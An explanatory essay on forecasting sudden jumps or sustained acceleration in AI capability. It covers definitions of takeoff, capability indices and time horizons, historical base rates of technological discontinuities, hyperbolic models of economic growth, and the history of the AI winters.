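# Forecasting discontinuous acceleration in AI capability

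## What counts as a discontinuous acceleration in AI capability?

A discontinuous acceleration in AI capability is a departure from the trend so large that years of ordinary improvement happen within months, or all at once. The idea is part of a longer-running debate about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers care about how quickly and smoothly capability grows during that period because this determines how much warning developers and governments get, and how many chances they have to correct a mistake.

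People who argue about takeoff often confuse fast, accelerating and discontinuous progress. Progress is fast when capability rises a great deal per year, accelerating when the yearly rise keeps growing, and discontinuous when capability rises well above its trend in a single step. AI could improve quickly at a constant rate, or slowly for decades with one large jump.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If a measure had been rising by 10 units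 a year and one invention puts it 50 units above trend, that is a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts says it uses judgement in deciding how to extrapolate, so two careful people can reach different sizes for the same event.

### Speed and surprise

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI-safety centre, separates speed from continuity. Speed is how quickly AI becomes far more powerful. Continuity is whether progress follows a pattern that people could have anticipated, so CeSIA describes it as a measure of "surprise". All four combinations are possible. In a slow, continuous takeoff, each model improves a little on the last, over years. In a fast, continuous takeoff, capability might double in a year, then in a month, then in a week, along a curve that forecasters could have predicted. In a slow, discontinuous takeoff, an unexpected training method might deliver three years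 of progress overnight, after which the field returns to its old pace. In a fast, discontinuous takeoff, breakthroughs cause sudden jumps while progress is already accelerating.

If progress is continuous, developers can test a safety measure on today's systems and expect the result to hold roughly for the next ones. The speed of progress determines how many months they have to do this. A historical record in which technologies rarely jump would be evidence against a sudden jump in AI capability, but not against a smooth takeoff lasting a few months.

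The usual vocabulary hides this. Many writers use "fast" and "discontinuous" as synonyms, and "slow" is also misleading. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that readers will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is further off. It may well be nearer in the gradual scenario, because weaker systems already speed up research before human-level AI exists. Capability on a given date can therefore be higher than in a world where little happens until one decisive insight. Discussion of the essay produced better terms, such as "smooth" and "sharp", but "slow" and "fast" remain common.

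### Four shapes, and the scale that makes them

Progress can follow four basic shapes. Under steady growth, capability rises by the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it rises by the same proportion every year, so its doubling time stays constant. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. A sudden jump takes capability from one level to another, after which progress may follow any of the other three shapes.

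If C is capability and t is time, steady growth is dC/dt = a and exponential growth is dC/dt = gC. A common form of faster-than-exponential growth is dC/dt = gC^(1+ε), with ε above zero. When ε is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, and infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Real capability can't become infinite, so a forecaster who fits such a curve has to expect the model to break before that date. The main lesson from the curve is that growth should speed up before the model breaks.

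The apparent shape of AI progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the longest task AI can manage starts at one hour and doubles every year, and each doubling quadruples the odds of success on a fixed set of eight-hour tasks.

| Year | Longest task (hours) | Hours gained that year | Doublings so far | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
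| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 94% |

Growth in the length of tasks an AI can complete looks like acceleration when measured in hours and like a straight line when measured in doublings. The success rate on eight-hour tasks alone barely changes for two years, jumps from 20% to 80%, and then its growth appears to slow, although the underlying process never changed.

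Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the length of the time axis. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve. In that sense the Industrial Revolution was continuous, although it looks like a sudden jump on a chart measured in millennia. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast".

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it, so anyone who claims acceleration should name the scale. A true step, by contrast, remains a step however the axis is smoothly stretched, although its apparent height changes. But AI models come out one at a time, so every record-breaking release is a small step. The definition of a jump therefore relies mainly on how far ahead of the trend a release is, measured in years.

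### Four definitions of takeoff

The oldest of the standard definitions describes a mechanism. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument describes a feedback loop but includes no timetable, and it does not establish that each round of improvement must be larger or quicker than the last.

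In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. As AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories are hard to apply because people disagree about which events mark the start and end of a takeoff.

In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that could be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history.

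Christiano's test is informative about how abruptly the economy changes, but much less so about whether AI capability jumped. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model. Let total output be human output plus AI output, with AI a perfect substitute for human workers, and let AI output triple every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, and takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before it began, AI output was 1/81 of human output and the total was 1.01, so the total grew 1.98-fold in those four years, just short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires. If AI output instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the first one-year doubling begins at a total of 3, up from 1.05 four years before, and the takeoff easily counts as slow. AI output grows as a smooth exponential in both cases.

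In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson defined takeoff by capability, as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The word "could" matters because firms may take years to adopt AI that already works. Davidson's central estimate was about three years. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, at human-level ability, so a three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense could be followed by a takeoff of days in Bostrom's.

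Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that much of the apparent disagreement among AGI forecasters comes from differing definitions. People who shared a definition and looked at the same data still disagreed substantially.

### The yardsticks

One of the two measures of capability that recur in current forecasts is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Within one to three years, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) usually becomes too easy to separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, using results from models tested on several of them to work out which benchmarks are harder.

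The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

which equals 50% when capability matches difficulty. Epoch fits all the values at once and then sets the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) sits at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The zero point has no meaning, so a score of 160 is not "twice" a score of 80. Differences are what count, and even they depend on the assumption that scores follow this S-shaped formula.

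GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index. Epoch AI lists its results as 92% on a set of grade-school word problems and 1% on a mock high-school mathematics olympiad. GPT-5, which scores 150 on the index, got 87% on the olympiad questions and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

A single benchmark is poor evidence of a jump because how fast its scores rise depends on its slope as well as on how fast capability improves. Two of the 41 benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At a steady 14 points a year, that is two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

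A model with a high ECI can also perform poorly on a real job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The other yardstick, the *time horizon*, has more natural units. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed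 results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable horizons above 16 hours, a serious limit now that leading models have reached it.

Analysts usually take the logarithm of the time horizon, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. That finding depends on the standard of success, however. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is weak if AI must meet the same success rate at every task length, but stronger if AI is compared with the reliability people achieve. The estimates also contain measurement error.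 In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one correction for noise in the human times lowers the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, or roughly half a doubling, though anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible.

Forecasters also need a measure of the inputs to AI, and they usually use *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields, and it rises as methods improve. If a company uses four times as much computing power, with methods that need only a third as much computing power for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. Effective compute can therefore grow while the stock of chips stays fixed, and arguments about AI that improves its own software depend on this possibility. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*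 (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses its capability scale to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves and to look for sudden accelerations.

### A jump and a steeper slope, side by side

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress could depart from this trend in at least two ways. If the trend stands at 168, a single model could score 182, a year ahead of trend, with progress then continuing at the old rate. Alternatively, the rate could double to 28 points a year without any immediate jump in the score.

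| Years later | Old trend | One-off jump of 14 points | Slope doubled to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 182 | 168 |
| 1 | 182 | 196 | 196 |
| 2 | 196 | 210 | 224 |
| 3 | 210 | 224 | 252 |

The jump puts the index one year ahead of the old trend, and that lead stays the same over the next three years. The steeper slope, a *trend break*, gains a one-year lead in the first year and another year's lead every year after that. The two scores are identical after one year, so a single reading at that point could not distinguish them. Sustained acceleration is an even stronger claim. If the slope doubled every year, to 28, then 56, then 112 points a year, the index would be 154 points above the old trend after three years, or eleven years ahead of it.

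The size of a jump in years also depends on the trend it is compared with. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, so compared with that trend, the same 14 points would be a discontinuity of more than two years.

For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch's earlier trend for reasoning models predicted about 168 that week, so the model was about six points above trend, or five months early. The upper end of the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model was almost exactly 174, which puts the score at the edge of ordinary variation. If later record-setters stay about six points above the earlier trend, the release was a small jump. If the lead widens, the slope has changed. If it closes, Fable 5.2 was an unusually good model on an unchanged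 trend.

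## How often have technologies jumped ahead of their trends?

One way to judge the chance of a jump in AI capability, before considering AI itself, is to look at how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts studied this from 2015 to 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, such as building height and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events clearly put at least one of these measures more than a century ahead of its trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

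The project's count of jumps of more than ten years rose from 68 in an earlier version to 88 in the current one, because a single event can cause jumps in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. Grace, one of the project's main authors, expects more checking to change many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

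### Turning a jump into years

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and paying for good examples. Discover magazine reported that the bounties ranged from $50 to $500. For each suggestion they investigated, the researchers chose something measurable and looked for historical data on it. About fifty suggestions remain unfinished or untouched.

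AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a jump at each data point by taking the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress and subtracting the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a measure that stands still for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once doesn't count as having jumped.

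AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a century or more "large". A researcher then judged a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. Of the 53 lesser events, five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends that were too noisy, short or patchy for the jump to be very surprising.

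The number of years of progress a jump represents depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend as well as its slope. Suppose a measure rises from 20 to 40 over a decade and then jumps to 320. The first two data points fit both linear and exponential growth. If the measure had been growing by 2 units a year, the jump of 280 units equals 140 years of progress. If it had been doubling every decade, the jump is three doublings, or 30 years of progress. AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly followed another pattern, and leaned towards exponential growth in doubtful cases, which makes jumps look smaller.

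In practice, the size of a jump can depend heavily on which trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all large ships, had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that. The same problem affects trends in the time needed to travel round the world. *Discontinuous Progress*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, gives two estimates of how far the first circumnavigation by plane, in 1931, was ahead of trend, 11 years and 40.5 years.

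### The ten large jumps

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
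| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Before 1858, messages between New York and London went by sea, and the quickest crossing took over a week. The first telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts timed a 140-character message and found a jump equal to two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but a ship would still have been quicker than the cable for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

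The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Planes then got faster every year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. When one did in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, because sixteen years of improvement in speed entered the record at once.

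The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Any missile that crossed was therefore bound to be much faster than every plane. The transatlantic record alone gave no warning of this jump, but Grace points out that someone watching the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted it.

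Nuclear weapons are the example people most often cite in arguments about AI. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered physical process and needed a critical mass of material to sustain the chain reaction. They also followed an exceptional investment of about $23 billion in 2018 prices. Grace lists these features as possible explanations for the jump but doesn't claim to know which mattered.

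Across the whole collection, jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful qualities, such as a ship's size, that aren't the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. If AI is similar, jumps should be more common in particular skills than in overall usefulness, though six trends are weak evidence.

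Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards, so one-off jumps and trend breaks may be less distinct in practice than in theory.

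### From ships and bridges to AI

About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. This is not an estimate of AI's chance of a jump. AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped, so it describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. However, the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Over the course of the project, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common, partly because the team kept finding ones it wasn't looking for.

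The researchers also chose what to measure after choosing the case. For a cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could have measured cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injured workers. They favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. This was reasonable for AI Impacts' stated purpose of learning what jumps look like, but it means the 32% isn't the frequency of jumps in any well-defined population of trends.

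A technology can also jump ahead on one measure without mattering much to the world. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, never filled its holds, and ended up laying telegraph cable. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. A search for jumps also misses some of the most important technologies. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, but AI Impacts found no robust jump in the number of books.

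A critic took this further in the comments on Sempere's essay on the same subject, arguing that with enough archival digging, almost any development looks continuous on some graph, but that this doesn't help people who weren't watching that graph. The critic thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were abrupt for other groups and their decisions. Progress in ships, for example, may have been gradual for European shipbuilders but not for the Aztecs. This is a good objection to using "continuous" to mean "safe", but a weaker one to counting jumps, because developers who are watching the right graph do get a warning.

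The ten-year threshold is the first of two further difficulties that concern AI in particular. Neither of the AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, contained a jump that large. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years. At the recent pace, ten years of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 140 points, seven times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A three-year jump would transform the field, but AI Impacts' method would not record it. In the same discussion, another reader imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project, ten thousand times as expensive as those of the time, and calculated that it would be slightly under four years ahead of trend.

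The estimated frequency of jumps also depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend, made up 1.4% of new data points, and accounted for 14% of all progress. If AI companies set ten records a year on some measure, the rate per data point implies about a 13% chance of such a jump each year, more than a hundred times the chance implied by the rate per year. The historical record gives no reason to prefer either rate for a field that moves this fast.

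AI Impacts considers the default chance of a large jump on the way to AGI quite low, and found the arguments that AI is an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

### A less selective sample

For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, which other people had written for another purpose. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps were big (24% of the sample), including those in aviation, radar, transistors and printing.

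To compare this with AI Impacts' figures, Sempere guessed that a closer investigation would find a third of the big jumps to be large and robust. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. He then measured how long the big jumps took to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start, if later. The average was 88 years, which implies about a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives a 0.1% chance per year for a technology picked at random.

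This equals AI Impacts' rate per trend per year, but the agreement gives only limited support to either estimate. AI Impacts' average includes trends that run back thousands of years through very sparse data, while Sempere's depends on the guess of one third. Sempere also relied on his own impressions rather than measurements, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him too ready to see them. But he didn't choose his sample for its jumps, which makes it the better starting point for a base rate.

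An AI Impacts researcher pointed out in the comments that some of the 50 entries are broad, like robotics, while others are narrow, like condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it has more chances to produce at least one jump. Sempere checked and found that big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow entries, at 24% each, but medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones.

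For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does have one, about a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Together these give a chance of between 5% and 6% over a decade, compared with 1% for a random technology. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way, and that one might argue the figures apply only while humans do the research.

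### When whole economies sped up

World output is a better precedent for sustained acceleration than any single machine. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long each doubling has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. Doublings then slowed, with the next taking 20 years and the one after that longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise observes that a naive extrapolation of the long-run trend points to enormous growth this century, but that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind that trend.

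The economist Robin Hanson sees this history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with a switch to a much faster rate between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode now taking over has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next switch is of similar size, the world economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

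Hanson called this estimate "remarkably precise", but its precision depends on how the model joins one growth mode to the next. His preferred version combines an old sector x and a new sector y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a low value of a makes the transition slow. His simpler version adds the sectors. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it needs an extra mode in the 18th and 19th centuries and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The forecast also rests on only three earlier transitions, and for the first, Hanson had to compare human output with the growth of animal brains.

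The model has had one partial test since then. In Hanson's preferred version, the industrial sector overtakes the older one in 2020. When the two sectors are equal, total growth should be halfway between their separate rates, or about 5.5% a year, but world output actually grows by about 3%. Hanson has kept the general forecast, though the details have varied. In the abstract of a later version, he writes that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects that at some point in the next century or so, the economy will take no more than five years to switch to doubling every month or faster. He admits in the same post that the data on foragers and early farmers are pretty poor.

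Others see continuous acceleration where Hanson sees steps. The best-known attempt is also the most notorious. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, so the predicted population goes to infinity. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. On this curve, the doubling time is always about half the time remaining until that date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For the end of 2025, the formula gives a population of about 200 billion, roughly 25 times the real figure.

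Nobody involved took the infinity literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported at the time that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. But the formula's predictions were good for a long time. A 1987 follow-up paper listed on Stuart Umpleby's website is titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to a historian Gibbs interviewed, the projections began to go wrong only around 1993, after more than thirty years.

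The economist Michael Kremer had by then proposed a reason why population might grow this way. More people produce more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and so a larger population grows faster. His 1993 paper applied this reasoning to a million years of population data, according to a study of long-run growth by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Unlike von Foerster's curve, Kremer's model allowed for the recent slowdown. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, far worse than that of his sequence of modes, although a curve with fewer adjustable parameters was likely to fit less well.

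The data may not be able to settle whether long-run growth came in steps or followed a smooth curve. In the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, David Roodman, who had built an elaborate statistical model of that growth, conceded that the data are so bad that the mathematics may add little to a verbal argument. Neither kind of model anticipated the past fifty years.

Cohen's explanation for the failure of the population forecast is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but less fair to von Foerster, whose paper ended by calling for a mechanism to hold down birth rates. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that his larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves.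 In Kremer's terms, the loop broke at the step where better technology was supposed to produce more people, and hence more ideas. A month before the predicted date, Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software. In that version, AI systems supply the additional researchers that population growth did not, because a company can add AI researchers as fast as it can find computers to run them.

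## What do the AI winters teach about forecasts of rapid progress?

By the usual count, AI researchers have twice promised human-like machines within a few years, attracted large sums, and lost much of that funding when the machines didn't appear. An *AI winter* is a collapse in funding and interest after high expectations fail. The usual dates are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to about 2000, although the historian Thomas Haigh denies that the first was a winter.

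### Promises and cuts, 1960 to 1980

The founders of the field were confident because their first programs worked. By 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had a program that proved theorems from a famous treatise on logic. In 1960 Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organisation. He expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in his 1967 book *Computation* that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

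Most of these early programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially as problems get longer. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 sequences and a ten-step problem has 10 billion. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Success on short problems was therefore weak evidence about long ones, and faster computers alone would not make the long ones solvable soon.

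Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. In a 1954 demonstration that made headlines, a computer translated 49 hand-picked Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. American agencies then spent about $20 million on the field. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of scientists that those agencies had set up, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding largely ended.

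Britain followed in 1973. The Science Research Council had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and he found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He stressed that methods that worked on toy problems would be overwhelmed by the explosion of possibilities in real ones. The government ended support for AI at most British universities, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983, with the £350 million Alvey computing programme. But according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh, so it was not a neutral test of progress.

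In the United States, most AI money came from the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. During the Vietnam War, Congress barred the department from funding basic research without a direct military use. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but the department kept following it. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI work, the agency spent about 60% of its computing money on basic research and 40% on applied work before George Heilmeier became director in 1975. Heilmeier roughly reversed those shares while the total stagnated, and he demanded milestones from researchers used to receiving money with few conditions.

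One of the programmes that ended in this period may have met its target. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition, aiming for a system that could recognise 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject. The US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to this goal and possibly exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled the planned second five years.

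Haigh disputes the idea of a "first winter" because the cuts hit a few famous laboratories while the field as a whole grew. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its parent organisation grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978. These figures show that the 1970s, which Roland and Shiman call "AI Autumn", fit poorly with the usual picture of a collapse. Membership measures interest rather than results, though, so the growth isn't evidence that AI was getting more capable.

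### Expert systems and the crash of the late 1980s

The AI boom of the 1980s rested on *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist by applying a set of rules. An engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and corrected the rules that led to mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgement. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts the computer maker DEC needed to build each customer's order. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that XCON began with 480 rules, and that DEC claimed XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

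Governments then joined in. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers with human-like intelligence. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States unless Washington spent heavily on expert systems. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Companies were spending more than a billion dollars on AI by 1985, mostly on their own departments.

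Some insiders saw the danger early. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years, in which Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation would fail, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He called this scenario unlikely, but much of it happened in roughly that time.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. These were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for less money, and an industry worth around half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the collapse of expert systems as a whole to their dependence on special hardware. That can't be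 the full explanation, because by 1992 firms were selling 29 packages for building expert systems on ordinary IBM-type personal computers.

Upkeep was a deeper problem. Companies bought expert systems to save on experts, then found they needed new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. A small change in knowledge or working practice could also make a system useless. Few companies could afford to keep their systems running, especially as the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists.

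Jacob Schwartz became head of computing research at DARPA in the autumn of 1987. He thought expert systems had succeeded through clever programming for narrow cases, not through any general principle of intelligence. He compared pursuing AI using existing ideas to rowing to the moon, which no number of rowers could do. Schwartz cut funding for AI and robotics by about a third in two years, and DARPA dropped its self-driving military vehicle. In Japan, the Fifth Generation project failed commercially.

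The term "AI winter" makes the timing seem tidier than it was. Total federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, a year after the winter is usually said to have begun. South Korean funding and publications also rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Schwartz put some of the money he saved into neural networks, the approach behind today's AI.

### Did capability slow as well?

| | Earlier | Later |
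|---|---|---|
| DARPA budget for AI and robotics | $47 million (1987) | under $31 million (1989) |
| Strategic Computing budget | $132 million (1988) | under $100 million (1990) |
| US patents related to AI, per year | about 100 (1985) | over 900 (1996) |
| Vocabulary of leading continuous-speech systems | 1,000 words (1987) | 23,000 words (1997) |

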